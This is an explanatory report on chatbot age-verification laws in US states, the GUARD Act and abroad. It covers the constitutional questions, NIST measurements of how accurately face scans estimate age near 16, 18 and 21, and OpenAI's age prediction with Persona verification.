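An age estimate can be wrong, so it matters how the operator responds to later evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), issued in August, states that the purpose of draft Rule 9 is to clarify which estimation methods suffice and to list factors for deciding whether an operator "willfully disregarded" clear and convincing information that a user was a minor. Suppose a face scan estimates that a user is 19, but she tells the chatbot every week about her eighth-grade teachers. An operator that ignored those messages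 after they were flagged would be in a weaker position than one relying on the scan alone.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing on the draft for 26 October. FPF (2026) had asked the department for flexible and interoperable age estimation rules, so that one method could be used in several states. That may be happening, since Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to meet the requirements in both Colorado and California.

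Colorado has also adopted an age signal for apps. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, developers must request the signal and use it to comply with the law, unless they have reliable evidence that the user's age differs from the signal. The chatbot bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation, but the official summary of the enacted law gives no figure, so the final amount is unclear.

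### The federal GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would go further than any of these state laws by banning minors from companion chatbots altogether. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. It had not become law by early December, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The two versions of the GUARD Act would affect adults very differently. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a substitute text from the bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, requires accounts and age verification only for AI companions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), introduced on the day of the committee vote, requires them for nearly every AI chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. Under the House text, an adult would have to prove her age before asking such a chatbot for a bread recipe.

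Even the Senate version might cover some general assistants. Its definition of an AI companion includes a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Many people tell an ordinary assistant about a breakup or a bad day at work, and the operator would have to judge whether the assistant's replies make it an AI companion under this definition.

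The Senate text requires operators to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law takes effect and restore each one once its user proves that she is an adult. Users can prove their age with government ID, or with age information from a bank, operating system or app store if it comes from a verified form of identification. The text also allows other commercially reasonable methods. A birth date typed by the user is not enough by itself. An operator that relies on an age signal based on a typed date could therefore comply with California's law without meeting the Senate text's requirements.

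Both versions also require operators to recheck verified accounts periodically. Rechecking is mainly useful for catching accounts that have passed from an adult to a minor, such as a younger brother. Operators may keep the age data no longer than reasonably necessary and may not share or sell it.

Under the Senate text, each violation of the age-check duties or the ban on minors would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000. The text would also make it a crime, with fines of the same size, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves. The House version caps these criminal fines at $100,000. The Senate text would leave in place state laws that protect users at least as well, so operators would still have to follow the rules in California and New York.

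### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Other governments mostly regulate chatbots through broader rules on online content. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography, including AI-generated images, to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at identifying children. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods including photo ID matching, facial age estimation and checks through a bank or mobile operator. As passed, however, the part of the Act on publishers' own pornography exempts text-only content. An erotic role-play without pictures could therefore fall outside the age-assurance requirement, though services where users share chatbots or conversations with each other have separate duties.

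The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and it prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not impose a general age check on chatbots. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

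Australia is closer to the American states. Industry codes registered by its online safety regulator, eSafety, have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require age assurance before a chatbot capable of sexually explicit conversation or certain other harmful material can provide it to users, with 18 as the dividing line. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. (Australia's better-known minimum age of 16 is for holding social media accounts.)

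### A line at 18, and none at 21

Under the American laws, protections for minors end at 18. The laws differ on what counts as proof of age and on what adults can use without providing it.

| Law or bill | Ages that matter | Can a typed birth date show that a user is an adult? | What can an adult use without a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 18, with some rules changing at 16 | In an app, through the age signal; in a browser, not under the proposed rules | The child version, if the operator offers it to everyone |
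| New York | 18 | No | A version without the twelve features |
| Colorado | 18 | Depends on the final rules | Operators must estimate every user's age |
| GUARD Act, Senate text | 18 | No | Chatbots that are not companions |
| GUARD Act, House text | 18 | No | Only narrow, single-purpose bots |

None of these laws sets a limit at 21 or ties access to a chatbot function to the legal age for buying alcohol, betting, consenting to sex or driving. California's age signal has lower bands at 13 and 16, but they group children for privacy and safety rules, not for those activities.

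The laws come closest to using another activity's age limit in their rules on alcohol. California's law requires operators to take measures against encouraging a child to drink, but it defines a child as someone under 18. New York restricts outputs that facilitate "unlawful" alcohol use, which indirectly brings in the state's drinking age of 21, but the restriction protects only users under 18. Once an operator has properly established that a 20-year-old is not a minor, New York's statute does not stop the chatbot from helping her get served in a bar, even though it may be helping her break alcohol law.

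The New York wording also affects plain information. For example, giving a margarita recipe to a 16-year-old who has said she is making drinks for her friends tonight might now count as facilitating unlawful drinking. Neither the California text nor the New York text mentions gambling or driving.

A provider can therefore comply with every law in the table without knowing which of its adult users are old enough to order alcohol. California's age signal puts all of them in one category, "18 and over".

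The statutes also give providers little help in choosing an age check. The California, New York and GUARD Act texts use words such as "reasonable" and set no maximum error rate. It is unclear whether a face scanner that wrongly passes one in ten 17-year-olds would be reasonable, and the provider carries the risk until regulators or courts decide.

### What the Supreme Court decided about age checks

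The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict speech, including by making people prove their age before receiving it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, the government needs an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

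In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the Texas age-check law for sexual websites and upheld it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and may use ordinary means to enforce that restriction, including proof of age. It noted that Texas also requires proof of age for alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets. Adults keep their right to see the material, but the majority treated the burden of showing ID as incidental to a lawful restriction on minors. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law imposed a content-based burden on speech that adults have a right to receive.

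The parts of the chatbot laws that cover sexual material are fairly secure after *Paxton*. The rest are less secure because the Court's reasoning began with the state's power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that power may not cover other speech. Minors have a right to most other speech, as the Court held in the 2011 video game case. For example, a chatbot's opinion about a film is not obscene for a 16-year-old. If the state cannot ban her from reading it, an age check that stops her is not merely enforcing a valid ban, and the burden on adults is harder to call incidental. A court could then apply strict scrutiny.

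States can respond that they are regulating the design of a product, such as its memory, time limits or simulated affection, and not singling out ideas. That argument is stronger for a daily time limit than for New York's restriction on "personal opinions", which is hard to describe without referring to what the chatbot says. Courts have not settled how much of a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, declined to hold at that early stage that the output of the companion app Character.AI was speech.

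The Supreme Court's closest signal so far came in August 2025, when it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age verification and parental consent for social media accounts while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. His opinion is not binding, but it suggests that *Paxton* did not settle the matter for services that carry mostly ordinary speech.

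A successful court challenge might remove only part of a chatbot law. Under both the California and New York texts, if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in effect. A court could strike down New York's restrictions on flattery and opinions but leave the one on sexual conduct, along with the duty to check ages before offering such conduct.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the kind of check matters. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) proposes judging an age-check system by how reliably it detects minors, how well it protects data, and how convenient it is for businesses and for consumers. Improving one of these often worsens another. The paper's main example is a Tennessee law for websites with material harmful to minors, which requires a live photo matched to an ID, a new check every 60 minutes and seven years of anonymised records.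 The photo and repeated checks make it harder for a teenager to use an adult's session, but they also expose adults to more risk and inconvenience. Liu and Scheffler argue that these burdens are relevant to whether the law is adequately tailored.

Liu and Scheffler wrote about state laws on sexual content, but their argument also applies to chatbots. An age check that appears only when a user turns on a romantic persona burdens less speech than one required before any use of a general assistant. On that measure, the Senate's GUARD Act is easier to defend than the House version. The argument also favours asking for stronger proof of age only for functions that need it.

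### The dispute over mandatory checks

Supporters of these laws begin with deaths they link to chatbots. LaCasse reports that at the signing in New York, Hochul described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that his interactions with ChatGPT contributed to it. "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" without acting, he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. In California, Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* presented SB 1119 as necessary to keep children safe as chatbots spread. The GUARD Act's findings also list sexual content, grooming and emotional manipulation as harms.

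These cases are a strong argument for crisis protocols but a less direct one for age checks, since California already requires a suicide protocol for users of every age, and a 30-year-old in crisis needs one too. The case for checking age rests more on restrictions that most adults would not accept for themselves, such as a ban on romantic role-play or a two-hour daily limit. If lawmakers want those restrictions only for teenagers, someone has to tell teenagers and adults apart, and a rule that depends on what the operator knows gives the operator a reason not to check users' ages.

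The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the GUARD Act soon after senators introduced it in October 2025. It argued that the bill would make adults hand over identity documents or biometric data to use everyday tools, which would end anonymous use and create stores of data that thieves could steal. It also argued that vague definitions would push companies to block teenagers from useful services. The privacy objection still applies in full to the House version. It applies less to New York's law, which requires providers to offer an option that needs no ID or keeps the user anonymous, and less still to California's, which lets an operator skip the checks by protecting everyone. EFF's worry about teenagers losing access is harder to dismiss, because an operator in California that excludes minors avoids risk assessments, parental controls and audits, and for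 some companies that will be the cheapest way to comply.

Since 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally sceptical of heavy technology regulation, has favoured a different arrangement, in which parents would switch on a "child flag" in a device's operating system. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and adults would not have to prove their age. But a child whose parents never set the flag would look like an adult, and the children with the least attentive parents may be the ones who need protection most. California's age signal partly follows this idea, but every device account gets an age, so it does not depend on parents opting in.

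Business groups objected mostly to cost and scope. The California Assembly's *SB 1119*, a committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill overly prescriptive, and that a startup group said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final text exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032, but not from the age duty. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier draft of the New York bill would effectively put an age gate in front of every user. It also warned that poorer students would suffer most if companies withdrew AI tools those students use instead of private tutors.

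Much of this disagreement depends on facts the statutes don't settle, especially how often a check that doesn't require ID would mistake a 17-year-old for an adult or wrongly block a 19-year-old. If error rates near age 18 are low, a quick face scan could satisfy these laws without requiring most adults to show ID. If they are high, operators will have to let more teenagers through or ask many more adults for ID, and EFF's objection becomes stronger.

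## How accurately a face scan separates ages around 16, 18 and 21

A face scan can keep nearly all 17-year-olds out of an adult feature, but the settings that do this also stop nearly all 19-year-olds. By August 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, had tested 33 age-estimation algorithms. At a common setting, one of the most accurate passed about 2% of 17-year-olds and 6% of 19-year-olds, but 98% of 34-year-olds. The other 94% of 19-year-olds would have had to prove their age another way.

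### From a photograph to an estimated age

The software finds the face in an image, usually a frame from the user's camera, and feeds it to a neural network. Developers train the network on photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting it until its estimates come close to those ages. For a new face, the network returns an age such as 22.4, though some algorithms return only whole years. Each estimate takes between a few hundredths of a second and just over a second on one processor core.

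Age estimation differs from face recognition, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Age estimation needs only one photograph, which the provider can delete as soon as it has the estimate.

The same person can get quite different age estimates from similar photographs. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000, holding the camera similarly each time, and NIST bought 1,991 of them. The estimates changed by about one to three years on average from one photograph to the next, depending on the algorithm. They were also usually too high, often by around five years. Some of the error therefore varies with lighting, hair and camera, while the rest persists across photographs of the same person.

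An underage user is more likely to pass if she can try again. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 10% chance of passing each scan when the minimum age is 21. If the results were independent, three attempts would give her a 27% chance. Her real chance would rise by less because part of the error is the same each time, but a provider that allows unlimited attempts will still pass more underage users than expected from the published rates.

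### The challenge age as a formula

Providers allow for these errors by setting the challenge age above the legal limit. Hanaoka and colleagues describe a challenge age of 25 as common for a limit of 18.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that a person passes, with an estimated age of at least T, is:

**P = 1 − Φ((T − a − b) / σ)**

- *a* is the person's true age.
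- *b* is the bias, the average of estimated age minus true age. It is positive if the software tends to make people look older.
- σ (sigma) is the spread, the standard deviation of the errors around that average.
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre.

A person who is exactly 20 has a 9% chance of passing a challenge age of 25 if the software overestimates her age by one year on average, with a standard deviation of three years. The challenge age is then (25 − 20 − 1) / 3, or 1.33, standard deviations above her average estimate, and about 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Raising the challenge age to 28 cuts her chance to 1%. With a challenge age of 21, which leaves no margin, she passes half the time.

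In the formula, the chance depends only on the gap between the challenge age and the true age. A 17-year-old facing a challenge age of 25 has the same 1% chance as a 20-year-old facing 28. This suggests adding three years to the challenge age when a check moves from a limit of 18 to a limit of 21.

Real software follows the rule only roughly, partly because its bias changes with age. For example, an algorithm from the Czech Technical University in Prague overestimated the ages of 14-year-old East Asian girls by 3.7 years on average and those of 20-year-old women by 1.0, but underestimated those of 30-year-old women by 3.4. The errors also may not follow a bell curve, as Hanaoka (2025) warns in *FATE*, a set of slides on the evaluation, because they can be asymmetric. The formula helps show how a margin works, but a provider needs measured rates to choose a challenge age.

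### What NIST tests

NIST tests each algorithm on photographs of people whose date or year of birth is known. The August 2025 edition of its report covers algorithms from 20 developers and uses four main collections of these photographs.

| Collection | Photographs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | Visa applicants of all ages at US consular offices in Mexico |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | People aged 17 and over arrested in the United States; mostly sharp and well lit |
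| Application | 1.1 million | People aged 14 and over interviewed at US immigration offices; plain background, no glasses |
| Border crossing | 2.7 million | Travellers aged 14 and over, photographed by webcam in a hurry |

The most detailed results by age come from the application photographs, which are probably better than many phone selfies taken in dim rooms. NIST (2026) notes in its report cards for individual algorithms that the border photographs often have turned heads and poor lighting. These conditions affect some algorithms much more than others. With a challenge age of 25, yoti-003, from the British company Yoti, passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the application photographs and 19.7% in the border photographs. For idemia-002, from the French company Idemia, the figures were 0.9% and 1.3%.

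The main measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average difference between estimated and true age in either direction. If one estimate is three years too high and another is one year too low, the mean absolute error is two years. For people aged 18 to 24 in the application photographs, the error was 2.2 years for Regula Forensics' regula-000, 2.6 for idemia-002 and 3.3 for yoti-003.

If the errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, the σ in the formula is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, so a mean absolute error of 2.6 years implies a σ of about 3.3 years. NIST also publishes a standard deviation, but it can't be used as σ because it measures how much the sizes of the errors vary, ignoring their direction.

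A low average error doesn't guarantee a good age check. The algorithms incode-001 and ondato-000 both had a mean absolute error of 3.1 years for 18- to 24-year-olds, but at a challenge age of 25, incode-001 passed 5.3% of 17-year-olds and ondato-000 passed 10.8%. More recently, Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that roc_002, from the American company ROC, had one of the ten lowest average errors for most demographic groups in February 2026 but ranked only 25th for its false positive rate at ages 17 to 22.

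NIST's tests do not cover live sessions with a user who is trying to cheat. A working system usually needs to check that a live person is in front of the camera and to detect attempts to fool it, such as a mask or a photograph held up to the lens, but Hanaoka lists both as outside the evaluation's scope. NIST did run the algorithms on short videos, but only to see how much the estimates varied between frames. Its error rates therefore describe cooperative people, and a 16-year-old who draws on a moustache or plays a video of an older sister may pass as older more often than those rates suggest.

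NIST's photographs also come from consulates, police stations and border posts, not from people signing up for an app. When NIST released the first results, it said it planned to diversify the photographs to cover online safety better.

### Reusing a check for 18 at a limit of 21

A provider that already uses a face scan for adult features might want to use it for alcohol as well. The results show what would happen if the provider left the challenge age at 25. The table gives the share of each age group that passed, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The algorithm roc-000 is an early entry that ROC submitted in 2023.

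| Algorithm | 17-year-olds, T = 25 | 20-year-olds, T = 25 | 20-year-olds, T = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 1.9% | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| yoti-003 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| roc-000 | 10.3% | 29.5% | 10.0% |

At the same setting, idemia-002 would be more than five times as likely to pass a 20-year-old trying to buy alcohol as a 17-year-old trying to open an adult feature. Roc-000 would pass nearly three in ten 20-year-olds. The software works as designed in both cases, but a threshold of 25 is seven years above 18 and only four years above 21.

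Raising the challenge age to 28 restores the seven-year margin. For yoti-003 and roc-000, this brings the error rate for 20-year-olds down to roughly the rate for 17-year-olds with a challenge age of 25, as the formula predicts. For idemia-002, the rate for 20-year-olds is still 3.3%, well above the 1.9% for 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the three-year shift as a rough model and advise measuring the rates instead.

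A test's result also depends on the ages of the people in it. An average over ages 14 to 17 includes many 14-year-olds, whom the software rarely mistakes for 25-year-olds. Across that age range, roc-000 passed 4.1% of boys and 7.3% of girls, but its rate for 17-year-olds alone was 10.3%. A vendor's single figure for "under-18s" may therefore be accurate but understate the pass rate just below the limit, where users are most likely to get through.

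Hanaoka and colleagues try to deal with this by weighting each age by how many people are that age and how likely they are to try to get past the check. For a limit of 18, they assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try, but only about 1% of 13-year-olds. At a challenge age of 25, they report a weighted false acceptance rate of 0.3% for idemia-002 and 3.0% for roc-000.

Those figures look too low. They match the rates for single ages only if the weights are reversed, so that 14-year-olds count most and 17-year-olds least, and the formula printed in the report does reverse them. Applying the weights as the text describes gives about 1.5% for idemia-002 and 8.5% for roc-000. A provider that relied on the published totals would underestimate the rates by a factor of three to five.

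Accuracy has improved since the tests began, but not by much recently. Biometric Update reported that the first algorithms had false positive rates of 4.7% to 35.3% on application photographs at a challenge age of 25. By 15 May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, from the German company Dermalog, according to the publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The early figures match the rates for 17-year-olds that NIST gives for the same algorithms in its August 2025 edition, so the 1.7% is probably comparable with idemia-002's 1.9%. The difference between the two is smaller than the margin of error of one percentage point either way.

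### What a higher challenge age costs adults

Hanaoka and colleagues use the term inconvenience for the share of adults whom the scan sends to a second check. For a limit of 18, they calculate it as a weighted average:

**Inconvenience = Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ × FNRᵢ) / Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ)**

Here *wᵢ* is the share of the population aged *i*, *pᵢ* is the likelihood that someone of that age uses the system, and FNRᵢ is the share of people that age whom the scan stops. The published figures weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

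| Algorithm | T = 22 | T = 25 | T = 28 | T = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% | 25.1% |
| yoti-003 | 5.3% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 21.6% |
| roc-000 | 4.9% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 22.1% |

In each column, the algorithm that keeps out the most teenagers also stops the most adults. At a challenge age of 25, idemia-002 has a low false acceptance rate partly because it estimates that fewer young people are over 25, whether they are 17 or 22. But part of its advantage is real, because at a challenge age of 22 it stops slightly fewer adults than roc-000 does at 25, and both have a false acceptance rate of about 10% for 17-year-olds.

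Equal weights make the cost look small because they include so many people who are in no danger of being mistaken for a teenager. More than two-thirds of the ages from 18 to 71 are 35 or over, and idemia-002 stops almost nobody in that range. A chatbot with many students among its users has a different population. NIST publishes the pass rate for each age up to 34, which makes it possible to recalculate the figure for younger groups, again counting each age equally:

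| Adult users spread evenly over ages | Stopped by idemia-002, T = 25 | Stopped by regula-000, T = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 71 | 14% | 13% |
| 18 to 34 | 43% | 39% |
| 18 to 24 | 81% | 78% |

A provider whose adult users were all between 18 and 34 would therefore have to send about four in ten to a second check, three times the published rate. If half its adult users were in that range and half were older, idemia-002 would stop about 22% overall. The less strict roc-000 would stop about 61% of those aged 18 to 24.

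The burden on people old enough to pass is similar at a limit of 21. With idemia-002 and a challenge age of 28, about 15% of people aged 21 to 71 would need a second check to buy alcohol, if each age counted equally. Most of them would again be in their twenties.

These results bear on the dispute over whether chatbot laws will make adults show ID. A quick face scan can spare most people over 30 from showing ID, but at a challenge age of 25, idemia-002 would stop an 18-year-old 97% of the time. If a document is the only second check on offer, a law that seems to let adults choose a face scan will in practice require ID from most of the youngest adults.

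How low a provider can set the challenge age depends on how many minors it is willing to let through. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results, idemia-002 needs a challenge age of 26 to limit false acceptances to 1% of 17-year-olds, 23 to limit them to 5%, and 22 to limit them to 10%.

### Why 16 is the hardest limit

The better algorithms miss a person's age by two to three years on average, which is about the same as the gaps between the legal limits of 16, 18 and 21. In the visa photographs, cognitec-000, from the German company Cognitec, had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for both 16-year-olds and 21-year-olds, and about a third of its estimates at each age were wrong by more than three years. It did better with five-year-olds, with a mean error of 1.1 years.

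The same report lists the challenge ages that would keep each algorithm's false acceptances below a chosen rate. People one year under the limit matter most because they are the hardest to tell from people who have reached it.

| Legal limit | People to keep out | idemia-002: T for 10%, 5% and 1% | roc-000: T for 10%, 5% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15-year-olds | 19, 20, 23 | 24, 25, 28 |
| 18 | 17-year-olds | 22, 23, 26 | 26, 27, 30 |
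| 21 | 20-year-olds | 25, 27, 31 | 28, 30, 33 |

For idemia-002, the margin needed for a 1% rate is seven years at 16, eight at 18 and ten at 21. On that measure 16 looks like the easiest limit, but the people who fall inside the margin make it difficult.

An age limit of 16 usually exists to let 16- and 17-year-olds do something that younger teenagers may not. California's chatbot law, for example, lets operators turn memory on by default at 16. With a challenge age of 23, idemia-002 would pass about 1% of 15-year-olds, but also no more than about 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds. With a bias of one year and a spread of three, the formula gives almost the same pass rates of 1.0% at 15, 2.3% at 16 and 4.8% at 17. At least 95% of 16- and 17-year-olds would therefore have to produce another form of proof, and they are less likely than adults to have a document.

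Nearly everyone who passes a scan with that setting is an adult. The table shows that the same challenge age, 23, holds 17-year-olds to a 5% pass rate, so the scan could also serve as a moderately strict check at 18. A provider that already knows which of its users are over 18 would learn almost nothing more by running the scan again for a limit of 16.

Setting the challenge age at 16, with no margin, still leaves many errors. With the same bias and spread, the formula predicts that the check would pass half of people who are exactly 15 and more than a third of those who are exactly 14, and would stop a quarter of those who are exactly 17. Whether such a check is worth having depends on how serious its mistakes are. It might be good enough for choosing a default setting that users can change, but it would be a poor way to enforce a ban.

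Training a network only to classify faces as over or under a set age, such as 16, might work better than training it to estimate an exact age. NIST lets developers submit software of this kind, but Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that it was more accurate, and several developers had compared their ordinary age estimate with the cut-off. According to Hanaoka, a later version of the test limits the task to a few key ages, including 13, 16, 18, 21 and 25, which may give developers more reason to train such networks.

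Another way to improve accuracy is to give the software an older photograph of the user, taken at a known age. In results Hanaoka presented, this reduced the mean absolute error of one Idemia algorithm from 3.0 years to 2.0. It is of little use here, though, because a provider that knows how old a user was on a particular date can work out her current age without a scan.

Face scans can still help at 16 by sorting out the easy cases, since a 35-year-old will almost always pass and a 10-year-old almost never will. For users whose estimates fall in between, the provider needs other evidence, such as a document, a parent's confirmation or the way the account is used.

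### Differences by sex and region of birth

The rates so far are averages across groups whose results differ considerably. Of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition, 30 passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. Make-up might explain part of the difference, but the photographs come without the information needed to test that.

Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity, comparing people born in 34 countries in East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and South East Asia. They do not try to measure skin tone, because lighting and camera settings make it hard to measure from a photograph and because skin tone is only one of many features a network might use. The table gives some of the highest and lowest rates among 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25.

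| Algorithm | West African women | Eastern European women | West African men | Eastern European men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| regula-000 | 9% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| roc-000 | 22% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| dermalog-002 | 14% | 31% | 5% | 6% |

Samples for a single age, sex and region can be small, so differences of a few points may be chance, though larger gaps are less likely to be. The software usually overestimates the ages of young African women, but dermalog-002 made its worst mistakes with Eastern European women. A provider cannot assume that one product's known weakness applies to another, so it has to ask for results for the version it plans to use.

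These gaps also grow when a provider reuses a check at a higher limit. At a challenge age of 25, regula-000 passed 33% of 20-year-old West African women and 2% of 20-year-old Eastern European men, compared with an average of 12% for 20-year-olds. If a shop used that setting to enforce an alcohol limit of 21, about one in three 20-year-old West African women would get through without showing ID.

False rejections affect different people. Although 28-year-olds are well above every limit discussed here, idemia-002 at a challenge age of 25 stopped 30% of East Asian women and 10% of Eastern European men of that age. Those stopped would have to prove their age with a document such as a passport.

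A provider could raise the challenge age until the group with the highest false acceptance rate met the target. That would better protect teenagers in that group, but it would challenge more adults in every other group, including groups whose adults the scan already stops too often. Setting a different challenge age for each group would avoid some of these extra challenges, but the provider would have to classify users by sex and ethnicity and treat them differently as a result, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

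The gaps in accuracy between demographic groups seem to be narrowing. In April 2025, Hanaoka reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Biometric Update reported that by February 2026 the roc_002 algorithm had reduced the average error to 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for West African men, the lowest of any algorithm tested for either group. In May, it reported that two developers had further reduced the error for East African women.

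The regional results exclude people born in the United States or Britain. Hanaoka and colleagues left out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents because birthplace is a poor indicator of ethnicity there. An American chatbot provider therefore has no NIST figures by ethnicity for most of its users, and would have to test the scan on them to learn whose ages it misjudges.

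## How chatbots predict age from use, and how errors are corrected

Since January 2026, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has used people's account activity to predict whether they are under 18. The prediction covers only that age limit. OpenAI mostly reserves selfies and identity documents for adults who contest it.

### From account signals to the teen version

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of the user's conversations.

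A user who claims to be 22 might open an account in September, use it on weekdays only after three in the afternoon, and ask about quadratic equations and a locker that won't open. Together, these details make it more likely that the user is a teenager, though each could also fit an adult. A nurse on night shifts, for example, might sleep until three and be relearning algebra.

The process runs as follows:

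1. A user who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version, called ChatGPT for Teens.
2. For other users, the software predicts whether they are under 18. It can overrule an adult birth date.
3. If the prediction is under 18, ChatGPT switches on the teen version. OpenAI has said it also defaults to the safer version when it is unsure or has incomplete information.
4. The prediction can change later. Someone who has used the adult version for months may get an email telling her that her account has moved.
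5. An adult in the teen version can prove her age and leave it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Teenagers use the same app and model as adults, but OpenAI adds instructions, filters and screen features to their accounts, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is a research group at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It has no advertisements.

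OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes a statement by Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, that it should not call itself a friend either. Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break and a warning before they upload a sensitive image, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents who link their accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations.

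OpenAI now tests how its models handle requests from under-18s about age-restricted goods and services. The cutoff is 18 even for goods with a higher legal age, so a 20-year-old American, who cannot legally buy beer, gets the same version of ChatGPT as a 50-year-old.

### Proving an adult age to Persona

An adult who is placed in the teen version can open her account settings and follow a link to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show her full name, date of birth and photograph, though she may cover its number. Persona compares the selfie with the photograph.

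According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on either a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more information than whether the user meets an age threshold. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, written during the rollout, described the result as only a yes or no.

Face scans can reject most 19-year-olds, so many of the youngest adults may also need to show a document. The help page gives no challenge age (the minimum estimated age for passing the scan), so a 19-year-old cannot know in advance whether a selfie will be enough.

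A user placed in the teen version can also skip verification and stay there. In some places, however, the law requires users to verify their age to keep using the chatbot, and OpenAI uses Persona for this in Italy. Once a user verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. A user who dislikes having software study her habits can therefore show her face or passport instead, though not all accounts offer this option.

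TechRadar reported that the system had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in the teen version, and quoted a Reddit user who would rather delete his account than send a selfie. Such complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. Biometric Update criticized OpenAI for promoting the selfie as fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometrics or age verification.

### How often the prediction is wrong

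OpenAI acknowledges on its two pages about age prediction that the system makes mistakes, but it gives no error rate. The best-known figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both repeat this figure and an estimate that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

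The 12% is a false acceptance rate, so it doesn't measure how many adults are placed in the teen version. Neither account explains how OpenAI measured the rate, what cut-off it used, or whether the figure is still accurate.

The adult version probably has fewer than the 12 million teenagers you get by multiplying 12% by 100 million, because teenagers who state their real age go into the teen version whatever the software predicts. If half of the teenagers did so, and the 12% error rate held for the other half, the number would be 6 million. The error rate might be higher for those who lie, since their false age is one of the signals the software uses.

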